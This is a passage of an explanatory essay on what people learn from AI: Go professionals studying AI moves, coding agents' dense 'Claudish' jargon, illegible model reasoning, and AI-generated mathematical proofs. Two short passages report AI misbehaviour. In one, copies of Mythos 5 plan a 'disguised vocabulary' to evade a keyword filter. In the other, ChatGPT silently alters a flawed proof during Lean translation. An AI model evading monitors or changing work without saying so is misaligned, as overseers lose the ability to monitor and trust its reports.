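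This differs from ordinary improvement among amateurs, where tension falls as players get stronger, because beginners get into crowded local fights that leave everything nearby unsettled. To distinguish beginners' tension from that of professionals, the researchers also compared the distance between successive moves and the number of stones captured. On these two measures together, modern professionals are close to the programs and far from beginners.

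Cerioli and colleagues attribute the change to learning from AI, but the timing only partly fits. They link the rise around 2008 to early programs such as Crazy Stone. According to SMARTmania, programs of that generation needed a four-stone head start to beat top professionals. Professionals had little to learn from opponents that weak, so something else probably started the trend. The peak just after AlphaGo is better evidence of AI's influence.

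Higher tension doesn't necessarily show greater understanding. A player who memorizes an AI opening that leaves five groups unsettled will reach the middlegame in a tense position whether or not they know how to play it. The researchers' error figures suggest that professionals often don't. They counted a move as an error if it lost more than three points of territory, and looked only at games that either side could still win. Professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves, but their error rate was 5 to 10% from move 80 to move 150 and approached 15% around move 180, while the programs' rate stayed low throughout.

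Fatigue and time pressure may explain some of this increase. The comparison also includes only professionals who played after 2016, so it can't show whether they handle the middlegame better than their predecessors did.

### What professionals say

Professional Go players describe both copying AI's moves and working for a long time to understand them. According to a feature in *MIT Technology Review*, reproduced in part in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026), players now train to match AI's moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand the reasoning. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, chooses the same move as AI 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5%. In another passage, quoted in towforce's forum post *Article* (2026), a top player says AI seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension". Lee Sedol, who retired three years after losing to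 AlphaGo, says in the feature that copying moves from an answer key is no longer art.

Shin Jin-seo says in Dong-Ilbo's *‘신공지능’ 신진서 9단 “두고싶은 수와 AI 수 비교하며 몇년 씨름* (2026) that he at first saw no point in following AI moves that made no sense to him. He changed his mind after losing several times to players who had studied AI games. For two or three years from 2018, he spent about 90% of his study time on AI. He compared the move he wanted to play with the "blue spot", the move the program marks as best, and tried to work out why the program rated it higher.

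He now says that the blue spot isn't always the answer. In the middlegame, a move with a 50% chance of winning is hardly better than one with 49%, and the player has to judge which fits the game as a whole. He is claiming to know where the program's advice stops mattering, and someone who only copied the program would have no basis for that claim. But this is one exceptional player's account of his own thinking, and people can be wrong about why they play well.

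### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo in Seoul, starting each with two extra stones on the board, worth about 18 points. The games show what prepared knowledge can do and where it stops helping.

KataGo's second move in the opening game, an approach to a corner from an unusual distance, upset Shin Jin-seo's plans. In Son's report, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Shin says the move was perhaps a one-point mistake but made a month of preparation useless. It was weaker than the usual move but did more damage because he hadn't studied it. The opening doesn't fully explain his loss, though, since he stayed ahead until a fight around move 103.

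Two days later, Shin Jin-seo got a position he knew. KataGo invaded a corner, and he chose a complicated continuation that professionals call the "AlphaGo joseki", according to IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. The sequence lasted 53 moves, took about five minutes and settled roughly a quarter of the board. At that speed he was almost certainly playing from memory, but choosing the sequence was a strategic decision, because it left KataGo with less room to complicate the game.

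He then had to play without prepared moves. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that he had intended to avoid fighting, but at move 102 he cut a large white group in two, even though KataGo itself calculated a lower chance of winning for the attack than for a quieter move. He won by 4.5 points. Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026) reports that he could have headed for a similar sequence in the deciding game, but chose a different opening because he didn't want to win the same way twice. He won that game by 11.5 points.

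The head start makes these wins hard to interpret. He began each game with about a 99% chance of winning by the program's estimate, and he said afterward that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. In The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he says he still isn't confident he can consistently beat it with a two-stone head start. The commentator Park Jung-sang, also a professional, thinks that without ten years of learning from AI, a human player would not have been comfortable even with three stones.

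Another comparison supports Park. Chosun Online reports an estimate that the 2016 AlphaGo would need three handicap stones for an even game against today's KataGo. If that is right, a person who can play KataGo evenly with two is stronger than the program that beat Lee Sedol four games to one.

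## Terms coined by deployed language models

Coding agents are language models that edit files and run programs on a user's behalf. Much of what programmers learn from them is vocabulary. In 2026, many programmers complained that the agents had started to write in compressed English full of undefined terms. They nicknamed the style "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude models.

Even experienced people had trouble with the language models used. In Normcore Tech's *Write for people* (2026), an engineer reports no longer being able to follow the titles and descriptions of proposed code changes, now that models write so many of them. According to Xataka's *Ha nacido el "Claudés"*, the problem grew sharply with Claude Fable 5, released in June. OpenAI's agent, Codex, wrote more plainly but seemed to be developing the same problem.

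In one of Xataka's examples, Fable 5 could have written "the data are correct, but the format is hard to read". Instead, it said that the honest form of the answer was asymmetrical, gave this information, and then repeated it in sentence fragments. Its answer was about twice as long as the plain version, so compression is only part of what people object to.

Earlier Claude models had verbal habits too, but these rarely hid any information. *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) traces the best-known one, "You're absolutely right!", to July 2025, when Claude Code asked whether to delete some code and gave that reply after the user typed "Yes please". Readers can ignore that phrase, but they may miss a finding if they skip an undefined term.

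### Borrowed words and coined words

Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, built a translator that turns Claudish into ordinary English. In the university's *Q and A with the Experts*, Deng says many of its odd words turned out to be existing terms from technical fields that Deng didn't know well. Claude can use the precise vocabulary of many professions at once, and no single reader knows all of it. According to the university's introduction to the interview, Claude's writing is distinctive for how often it uses these words, how it combines them and how compressed its style is.

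| Expression | Where it comes from | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| "load-bearing" | Building | Other things depend on this part |
| "gated on" | Electronics and software | Happens only if a condition holds |
| "byte-identical" | Computing | Two files match exactly, including characters nobody can see |
| "verified red" | Software testing, where red marks a failed test | Someone checked that the test fails, here on the old code |
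| "xfailed" | A testing tool for the Python language | A test failed, as the programmers expected |
| "lazy-intermediate Lookup behavior" | Partly general programming, partly one conversation | Unclear without the conversation |

The last three come from conversations that Clark and colleagues collected. People outside those conversations know what "xfailed" means, so a reader can ask one of them or look it up, much as Putnam could rely on people who know elms. "Lazy" is also a standard term for a program that computes a value only when it is needed, and the capital letter suggests that "Lookup" is a name from the program itself. But GPT-5.6 Terra seems to have made up the compound "lazy-intermediate" for that conversation, so a reader won't find it in a dictionary and has to ask the model or go back through its work.

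Borrowed words can also mislead. Programmers have used "seam" since at least 2004 for a place where they can change what a program does without editing the code there. A reader who thinks of sewing will take it to mean the line where two parts join. That meaning is close enough to pass in conversation, but it leaves out the ability to change what the program does, which is why a programmer would look for a seam.

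Few of these expressions stand for concepts that machines invented. Any programmer knows that some parts of a program depend on others, even without the word "load-bearing". Most of the trouble with Claudish comes from unfamiliar names for familiar ideas, so it should be easier to fix than the difficulty grandmasters had with AlphaZero.

### Measuring the text

Clark and colleagues, who wrote the "reader-patience budget" sentence, collected text from 14 models to check whether the complaint is accurate. Nine were at or near the frontier: four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models from the Llama and Olmo families.

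The 14 models wrote in three settings. Twelve of them held casual conversations on ten topics, such as getting a first dog. The nine larger models also looked for bugs in five real software projects and discussed the results with each project's owner. All 14 wrote persuasive essays for seven school assignments, producing 980 in total.

The researchers then counted features that earlier reading experiments had linked to slower or more difficult reading.

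| Feature | Example | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more nouns stacked together | "class-time shutdown requirement" | Kimi K2.5 |
| A noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | Claude Fable 5 |
| A lifeless subject with a verb meant for living things | "the time objection misunderstands" | Kimi K2.5 |
| A relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | Kimi K2.5 |
| Related words far apart | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords" | Claude Sonnet 5 |
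| A pair of words that never occurs in the human reference text | "verified red" | Claude Opus 5 |

They also measured how predictable each word was from the two before it. These features make reading harder on average, but some phrases that have them, such as "the job you hate", are easy to read.

All nine larger models used more inanimate subjects and more rare word combinations than people did. This result comes only from the essays, because the researchers had no separate human score for either feature in the other two settings. American students in grades 6 to 12 wrote the human essays, all of which had scored 5 or 6 out of 6. Adult professionals might also use rarer word combinations than schoolchildren. However, nobody corrected the students' spelling, and each misspelled word would have made their word combinations look rarer.

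Most of the larger models also stacked more nouns in conversation than people do in film and television subtitles. Part of this difference probably comes from what is being discussed. One stack, "brokerage money market funds", came from a conversation about money, and characters in films rarely discuss those funds.

To deal with this problem, Clark and colleagues also compared each text with a paraphrase, which they made by having a program translate every sentence into Japanese and back into English. "Calendar it", for example, might return as "put it on the calendar". If a feature became rarer in the paraphrase, the model had presumably chosen it over a more ordinary wording. Rare word pairs became less common for almost all the larger models in every setting, and the same was largely true of nouns used as verbs and lifeless subjects. Stacked nouns mostly became rarer in conversation and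 coding, but in the essays their frequency changed significantly for only two models.

Translation programs tend to replace anyone's unusual wording, so a drop after translation isn't suspicious in itself. Comparing models is more informative. Text from the Llama models and the basic Olmo model changed little, while text from Olmo Think, which its developers trained to reason before answering, changed as much as text from the frontier models. Within the Olmo family, the change grew with each further stage of training. This suggests that the cause lies in the later training rather than in the human text that all these models first learned from.

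The trend can also reverse. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap.

All of these results describe text, and no human readers took part. Another Claude model played the "users" in the conversations, so the study can't show how much the features slowed readers down or whether people misunderstood what they read. The counts also don't measure undefined terms. The phrase "money market funds" adds to the total although most adults have heard of it, and a stack of nouns counts the same whether or not the model explains it in the next sentence.

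### Rewarding a model for brevity

Clark and colleagues used their length-penalty experiment to test the idea that rewards for correct answers, combined with a cost for long text, teach models to write densely. The small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, earned this reward for each sentence it wrote:

reward = 1 if the sentence is correct (otherwise 0) − λ × number of tokens

Each sentence had a long and a short version that were equally correct, such as "the book that the professor wrote" and "the book the professor wrote". The penalty λ was 0, 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1 per token. Some runs also had a second penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the original model. With both penalties, the best possible outcome for the model follows a simple rule:

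log(short ÷ long) after training = log(short ÷ long) before training + λΔ/β

Here "short" and "long" are the probabilities of the two versions, and Δ is the number of tokens saved. Suppose the model used both versions equally often at first, and the short one saves one token. With β at 0.04, a penalty of 0.01 should make the model choose the short version 56% of the time, and a penalty of 0.1 should make it do so 92% of the time. Without the second penalty, the short version keeps gaining for as long as training lasts.

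The model behaved much as predicted. Without the drift penalty, even the smallest length penalty made it drop "that" almost every time. When length was not penalized, runs ranged from always using the short version to never using it, so rewarding correctness alone did not push the model toward brevity. The model also dropped "that" in phrases that were not in the training, such as "sure (that)".

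The shift spread to only one of four less similar constructions, from "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof", and only without the drift penalty. The researchers also couldn't observe the training of the commercial models. Pressure for brevity doesn't explain why Fable 5 would write twice as much as it needed to, so Claudish probably has another cause as well.

### Jargon in a model's reasoning

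Vocabulary can drift further in text that nobody needs to read. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that the model's reasoning was somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon and, on rare occasions, almost completely illegible passages.

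The strongest examples come from training transcripts. Anthropic used older Claude models to summarize several hundred thousand of them, and researchers reviewed the summaries and related transcripts. In a few kinds of task, the model being trained began to use invented jargon, strange punctuation and emojis during long stretches of reasoning. It typically went back to more normal language shortly before it used a tool or replied to a person.

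A card puzzle produced the worst cases. Late in training, the model started the puzzle in understandable English, but in most of the longer attempts its reasoning gradually became incomprehensible. In the published excerpt, the model calls a card "celled" when it plans to put the card in one of a few spare spaces. A reader who knows the game could guess the meaning, since "cell" is an ordinary noun used as a verb. The model also calls three cards that compete for these spaces "the triangle". This is a real coinage and is useful while the model works on that deal, but it means nothing to a person who hasn't followed the previous moves. The excerpt also contains rows of skull emojis and a very long scream, which are hard to explain as attempts to shorten the text.

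The model returns to normal language before replying, which suggests that private jargon need not reach users, but some of the density does. People who tried the model before its release said that its writing was hard to follow in places and that it explained less about what it was doing.

Unreadable reasoning also matters to people who monitor models for signs of bad intentions. In one incident, several copies of Mythos 5 accidentally shared a workspace and shut down each other's programs. Some wrongly concluded that a keyword filter was responsible and decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". A monitor would need to distinguish such a deliberate code from a term like "the triangle", which was not meant to hide anything. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 was generally worse than its predecessor at hiding its intentions from a monitor that read its reasoning, even though its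 reasoning was denser.

### How models coin words

People also shorten words and make up names within a group. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) compared the words that language models coin with those Korean speakers had coined for the same ideas. They used only words the model had been unable to define, to limit the chance that it was recalling the answer.

In the first test, a single model received the parts of the word. For example, Korean speakers call economically inactive young people "rested youth", so the model received the Korean for "rested" and "youth". Models used the same method of word formation as people in 82% of cases. On average, commercial models produced exactly the same word 37% of the time, and models with downloadable weights did so 11% of the time. The 82% figure is partly due to the task, since someone who receives two whole words will usually join them.

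In the second test, which supplied no parts, four copies of a model played members of an online community over twelve rounds and had to describe a situation to outsiders. The researchers counted a name as a new word if at least two of the copies later gave it for the situation. These groups formed words by the same method as people in only 48% of cases. Abbreviations made up 32% of their words, compared with 16% of the words people had coined and 12% of those from single models in the first test. A single model without the parts also diverged from people, but only the groups shifted toward abbreviation.

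The instructions influenced this result. Without added instructions, groups coined a word in only 8 to 24% of sessions. Realistic personalities and a shared culture raised this to between 38 and 84%, and adding a sentence that listed ways to form Korean words raised it to about 90%. When that sentence mentioned only shortening, 44% of the new words were abbreviations. The neutral wording still produced more abbreviations than people had, but the test covered only 25 words, so the evidence for a preference is tentative.

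Abbreviations are hard for outsiders to understand because they remove the parts that hint at the meaning. The Korean word for a sudden awkward silence, *gapbunssa*, keeps one syllable from each of three words. In another part of the study, commercial models tried to define existing words from their form alone. They succeeded with 37% of institutional terms, which are mostly strings of whole nouns, but with only 27% of colloquial ones, half of which are blends and abbreviations. If people have the same difficulty, groups of agents may tend to coin the kind of name that is hardest for outsiders to understand. However, nobody asked people to interpret the models' words, and those words all named concepts that came from humans.

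### What users pick up

Many people who work with coding agents get used to the vocabulary. Deng now describes things as "[something]-gated" or "byte-identical" without meaning to. In *On not becoming a cyborg*, a programmer with a linguistics degree says that "load-bearing" came to mind as they were writing a blog post and felt like exactly the right word, although it had obviously come from Claude. "Belt-and-suspenders" and "earns its keep" kept coming to mind too. Xataka reports that one startup founder was considering a hiring test in which candidates translate a paragraph of Claudish, to see whether they had spent enough time with coding agents.

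These accounts show that people learn to use the words, and perhaps to follow them, but not how well people understand what the agent has done. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to that question, though it concerns code rather than vocabulary. Fifty-four computer science students built a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a 5-by-5 board. Half worked with an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

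The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements. Everyone then answered questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions.

| What the question asked for | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which names and elements appear in the code | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is their own | 59% | 96% |
| What a piece of code is for | 63% | 86% |
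| What would happen if part of it changed | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50% on the second question, so the agent users could barely recognize the code they had just submitted. They did as well as the others at predicting the effect of a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how the game behaved.

Finally, both groups had to add new features with only the chatbot to help, and they did about equally well. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the agent users' better starting code raised their performance on this task by about 18 percentage points, while their weaker comprehension lowered it by about 20. The students knew they understood less but still preferred the agent.

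The agent in this experiment ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, so the students were not struggling with Claudish. But the experiment shows that people can accept and submit an agent's work with little idea of what is in it, and they could easily repeat its terms without understanding them.

A similar test could check whether people understand the terms. Suppose an agent reports that "the export is gated on the audit flag", meaning that the export runs only when the flag is on. A reader who thinks of a closed gate might conclude that the flag blocks the export. That reader and one who understood the term could both repeat the sentence in a meeting without anyone objecting, but they would give opposite answers if asked what happens when the flag is off.

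### Definitions, glossaries and plain rewrites

Users have tried various ways to curb these terms. mcp.directory's *Stop Claude from inventing jargon* suggests, among other things, lists of banned words, a compulsory glossary and a second pass by a reviewer. A ban works on "load-bearing" but not on compounds nobody has seen yet. Jadhav thinks only a new model can get rid of a model's favorite phrases. The improvement in Opus 5.5 fits this view, though instructions may still suppress the phrases for a while.

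Defining a coined term at first use is the most direct remedy, because only the agent can supply the definition. Defining "lazy-intermediate" would take perhaps a dozen extra words. But the definition may be wrong. When Hewitt and colleagues asked a model to describe neologism tokens, the new words they had trained it to use, some of its descriptions would have misled a person.

Definitions may also help less when readers think they already know the word. Kim, Jeon and Lee asked commercial models how Korean words had been formed. Giving the models a correct definition raised accuracy by 10.8 points for words newer than their training data, but by only 3.3 points for older words. Because the study tested models, it is only weak evidence about people, but the result resembles how first guesses about "prompt injection" have persisted.

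Glossaries, such as the dictionary that comes with Deng's translator, work well for borrowed terms, which keep roughly the same meaning across conversations. A general glossary can't include a phrase that an agent has only just coined. A glossary also doesn't help someone who misreads "gated on" without realizing it, because they have no reason to look it up.

More explanation isn't always better. Among Balepur and colleagues' agent users, those whose code had a larger share of comments understood it less well. This was an exploratory result from 27 people, and the comments may have been poor. One participant wrote that comments showed where to add new features, but that it was still hard to understand everything without having fully reviewed the code.

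Asking for a plain rewrite helps with every term at once, including those that the reader would have misread without noticing. Xataka points out that rewriting every message uses tokens, which cost money, so some programmers find it cheaper to learn the dialect. The greater risk is that the rewrite leaves out something the technical term conveyed:

- "The files are byte-identical" becomes "the files are the same". Two files can look the same on screen and still differ in an invisible character that makes a program fail.
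- "The test xfailed" becomes "the test failed". The reader may now spend an hour on a problem the programmers already knew about.
- "The tests were verified red against the original" becomes "the tests were checked". This drops the evidence that the tests can detect the bug.

A careful writer can avoid these losses by keeping the term and explaining it, as in "byte-identical, meaning that even the invisible characters match". Clark and colleagues' translations through Japanese, a kind of automatic plain rewrite, made the text more ordinary. But they relied on earlier work to claim that such paraphrases keep the meaning, and that work did not involve agents' bug reports.

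A rewrite that also shortens the text can remove steps the reader needs. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models the beginnings of stronger models' reasoning and measured how often the weaker models then reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 stronger models, but its reasoning ranked eleventh for usefulness. Magistral-Small wrote some of the shortest reasoning and ranked last. Kimi K2 Thinking, which was also among the most accurate, wrote much longer reasoning and ranked first, so a capable model can still show its steps. People can't use steps that the text leaves out either, though they may need different steps than weaker models do.

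Roytburg and colleagues studied only open models, because the companies behind the leading commercial models provide summaries of the reasoning instead of the original. A summary might be easy to read even if the original looked like the card puzzle, and the user couldn't tell.

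## AI-made proofs and what mathematicians take from them

Readers of an agent's summary often can't tell whether they have misunderstood it. Correctness and understanding are easier to separate in mathematics, because a computer can check every step of a proof whose ideas nobody grasps. Someone first has to write the proof in a formal language, usually Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how a small program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if each step follows from basic axioms.

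Mathematicians can also build on a theorem without following its proof, and did so long before AI. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London says that some papers have 20 authors, each of whom understands only their own part. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the Fields medalist Peter Scholze asked for a computer check of a proof in 2020 because nobody else knew the field well enough to vouch for it. Scholze understood the argument himself, but there may be nobody who understands an AI-made proof.

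Mathematicians can show they understand an idea by using it to solve a different problem. In May 2026, a few did this with an idea from an OpenAI model.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a slightly better arrangement and conjectured that no arrangement could beat it by much. More precisely, for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+δ) once n was large enough. On May 20, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture.

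Erdős's arrangement is a square grid, shrunk so that a very common distance becomes 1. Each point in a large grid has 8 others at distance √5, because 5 = 2² + 1² and the steps can go in any direction. It has 16 at distance √65 and 32 at distance √1,105. Since 65 is 5 × 13 and 1,105 is 5 × 13 × 17, each extra prime doubles the count. (This works only for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4.)

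But adding the prime 17 also requires about 17 times as many points. The primes have to keep getting larger, so each doubling multiplies the number of points by more than the last. In the blog post *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao estimates that if the primes are all about size T, the number of unit distances is roughly n^(1 + log 2/log T). That is about n^1.10 for primes near 1,000 and n^1.05 for primes near a million, so the advantage fades as n grows.

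The OpenAI model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. Mathematicians can write a grid point as a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. In this system 5 is no longer prime, since 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and the doubling comes from choosing between the two factors. A larger system might also include √3. Describing each number then takes four whole numbers instead of two, and this count is called the system's degree. In a system of degree 20, a single prime can split into 20 factors, or ten pairs, which give ten doublings. Erdős's grid would need ten different primes for that. Each doubling is now as easy to get as the one before, so the advantage no longer fades.

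Larger systems also have drawbacks, because their numbers can be more thinly spread and may factor into primes in more than one way. The model used a 1960s construction named after Golod and Shafarevich to keep these losses small enough for the doublings to outweigh them.

The gain, δ, is still tiny. An early version of the proof gives δ = 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, a number theorist, soon raised this to 0.014, and by July the record was about 0.036. Its value cannot exceed 1/3.

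### What people had missed

Nine mathematicians, including Sawin, checked the proof and rewrote it in a few pages. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the ingredients were already known. Other researchers had used the same number systems to design codes and pack spheres. The proof's new step was to let the degree grow while the primes stayed fixed. So the machine's concept was a new combination of familiar parts, which should make it relatively easy for experts to learn.

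One of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had tried to build a counterexample from number systems of limited degree. He had also thought of increasing the degree, which he found a "very scary dynamic" that often fails. Sawin gives a technical reason why people might have given up. For any one fixed number system, the calculation gives essentially the same answer as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests that a higher degree would help.

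Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, proposes 2^k + t as a rough measure of how hard a proof is to find, where k is the length in bits of the hints an expert would need and t is the time the expert would then take to finish the proof. The first term is 2^k because someone without the hints could try every sequence of k bits. For the unit distance proof, the first two hints would be to look for a counterexample and to generalize Erdős's grid. Sawin suggested a third, to raise the degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers suspects that the full list is fairly short.

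Gowers meant this as a measure of discovery, but it also indicates how much a reader has to learn. An expert who needs only a few hints to find a proof needs little more than that to understand it. The same hints would be useless to someone unfamiliar with number fields (the technical name for these systems).

The nine clearly understood the proof. After reading it, Sawin saw that one prime, used many times, could replace the model's longer list of primes. Sawin could also say why the technique stops working for the related problem of arranging points so that they have as few different distances as possible. There, a prime p improves the count only by a factor of 1 + 1/p, instead of doubling it. For p = 101 that is an improvement of about 1%, too little to make up for the losses.

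### A second conjecture a week later

About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) disproved another well-known Erdős conjecture in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*. The conjecture was about how many different sums and products result from adding and multiplying every pair of numbers in a set, including each number paired with itself. For a large set, at least one of the two counts was supposed to be close to the square of the set's size. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} gives 7 different sums and 9 different products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} gives 10 sums and 7 products. Evenly spaced numbers give few sums and repeated doubling gives few products, but it is hard to keep both counts low.

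Earlier mathematicians had combined the two patterns by multiplying every number in an interval by every number in a short doubling sequence, but this gained very little. Bloom and colleagues built the same combination in a number system of high degree d. They replaced the interval with a d-dimensional box of numbers and the doubling sequence with units, which are whole numbers of the system whose reciprocals are also whole numbers of the system. For example, 1 + √2 is a unit because its reciprocal is √2 − 1. The number of products is smaller than the square of the set's size by a factor of at least 2^d, and the number of sums stays limited. The construction works for real numbers but leaves the conjecture open for ordinary whole numbers.

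In *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields* (2026), Thomas Bloom uses an easier example to explain the common idea that repeating a small gain in every dimension turns it into a large one. Pairs of numbers from the set {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14} have 26 distinct sums and 25 distinct differences. If each point is instead a list of d numbers from the set, there are 26^d sums and 25^d differences. With d = 100, there are about 50 times as many sums as differences.

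The conjectures concern points on a line or in a plane, which is a difficulty because these have only one or two dimensions. A number system of degree d solves this because each of its numbers behaves like a list of d coordinates but is still a single point on the line or in the plane. Once someone has pointed this out, other mathematicians can look for a small gain in their own problem and cite the literature for the existence of suitable number systems. Lee, Pohoata and Zhu (2026) do this in *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances*, using the number-system result as a "black box". So even people who understand the technique well may not follow every part of it.

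The speed of the transfer is less surprising given that Bloom and Sawin, two of the four mathematicians who wrote the second disproof, had both worked on the rewritten unit distance proof and already knew the idea well. But Bloom did not know much algebraic number theory a month earlier, and wrote the blog post for readers in that position. The four mathematicians used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board and took one short lemma from it, but say the main ideas were their own.

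The transfer didn't strictly require people either. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) reports that a GPT-5.5 Pro agent also disproved the conjecture by itself. The paper's author then used GPT models to help understand the agent's proofs.

### Names for the technique

Bloom and colleagues reused the idea before it had a settled name. In *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem*, Pohoata (2026) then called using more primes "horizontal amplification" and using a higher degree "vertical amplification". The names suit number theorists, who already speak of towers of number fields, but most other people would learn very little from them.

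Pohoata used both kinds to disprove a third conjecture, about how many values a polynomial must take. Square numbers can leave only some remainders. When divided by 5, for example, they leave only 0, 1 or 4, three of the five possible remainders. Pohoata chose a polynomial whose values are restricted in the same way. If 5 splits fully in a system of degree 10, the restriction applies ten times, leaving 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, of the possibilities.

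Other mathematicians took up the names within weeks. Tao used them to put three unit distance constructions on one scale. Erdős's is horizontal, OpenAI's is vertical, and a later one found with Anthropic's Mythos model mixes the two. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) contrasts its own use of number fields with vertical amplification. The name was useful there because readers could look up what it covered and see why the new method didn't fit.

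The idea has also spread to fields further from geometry. *Communication complexity of point-line incidences over the reals* (2026) applies it in computer science. The paper explains number fields from the beginning and calls the different ways of reading each number "views". In November, *Power loss for the local Mizohata–Takeuchi estimate on smooth hypersurfaces* (2026) used the idea in the study of waves, under the heading "Arithmetic amplification". It follows Bloom's presentation of the argument, so by then people were learning the machine's idea from a human explanation.

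In all of these cases, people named what the machine had found. There are few documented cases of mathematicians interpreting a term that an AI system coined in a proof. One comes from the Lean code for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The code defines a `derivativeWord`, a list of true and false values in which "false" means "differentiate in the first direction" and "true" means "differentiate in the second". For example, [false, true, true] stands for one derivative in the first direction and two in the second.

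In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) worked out what the term meant by reading its definition in the code, and in their own formulas they replaced it with the standard term, "multi-index". Most mathematicians could probably have guessed that the name had to do with derivatives, but not which value stood for which direction. This was an easy case, since people already had the concept and the code contained an exact definition.

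### A checked proof and a different written proof

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smoothly flowing fluid can develop a point where the equations describing its motion break down. OpenAI announced in September that its model had proved that this can happen. The written proof is 166 pages long. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano thinks the proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing", but that people can't yet learn much from it.

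OpenAI also published a Lean version, which passed the computer check. Bastounis and colleagues show that this version differs from the written argument, so the check does not establish that the written argument is correct. In a small example of how this can happen, they gave ChatGPT a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but the proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. When asked to translate this proof into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result.

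The written and Lean versions of the Navier–Stokes proof differ more subtly. To control the first m derivatives of a certain function, one written lemma requires m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem requires m + 5. Both arguments add up infinitely many terms, one for each point of a two-dimensional grid. About r grid points lie at distance r from the center, so terms that shrink like 1/r³ contribute about r × 1/r³ = 1/r² at each distance, and these contributions have a finite sum. The written proof uses terms of this size. The Lean proof uses terms that shrink like 1/r⁴, which is faster than necessary and requires the extra derivative. Elsewhere, the two versions differ in both the estimate and the method of proving it.

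This doesn't put the theorem in doubt. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen says that the Lean code probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. But it is a problem for people who want to understand the solution, because in these places anyone studying the paper learns an argument that the computer did not check, and the argument it did check may exist only as code.

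### Using results that nobody can explain

In October, OpenAI's model proved a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which concerns shapes defined by polynomial equations. According to Life.ru's *Ответ есть, а объяснения нет*, the number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that the result removed several technical obstacles from Kim's own work. Kim was glad to have the answer but didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, which mathematicians had not finished checking.

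If proved, the Riemann hypothesis would be an even clearer case of a theorem that people can use without understanding the proof. It is a precise claim about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. In 1976, Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below x is off by less than (√x × ln x) ÷ (8π) for every x from 2,657 upward. For x = 1 trillion, the error would be at most 1.1 million in a total of 37.6 billion primes.

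On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis, so anyone can now rely on Schoenfeld's bound. The proof, found with Claude, is about 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

The computer checks were unusually thorough. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, an independent rebuild on an isolated machine reproduced the proof file byte for byte, and two separately written checkers accepted it. Each checker comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. Other tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files is the Riemann hypothesis as Lean's main library states it. But the mathematician Daniel Litt says no human understands the proof yet. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that even Alpöge, who steered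 the early work, doesn't follow all of the arguments.

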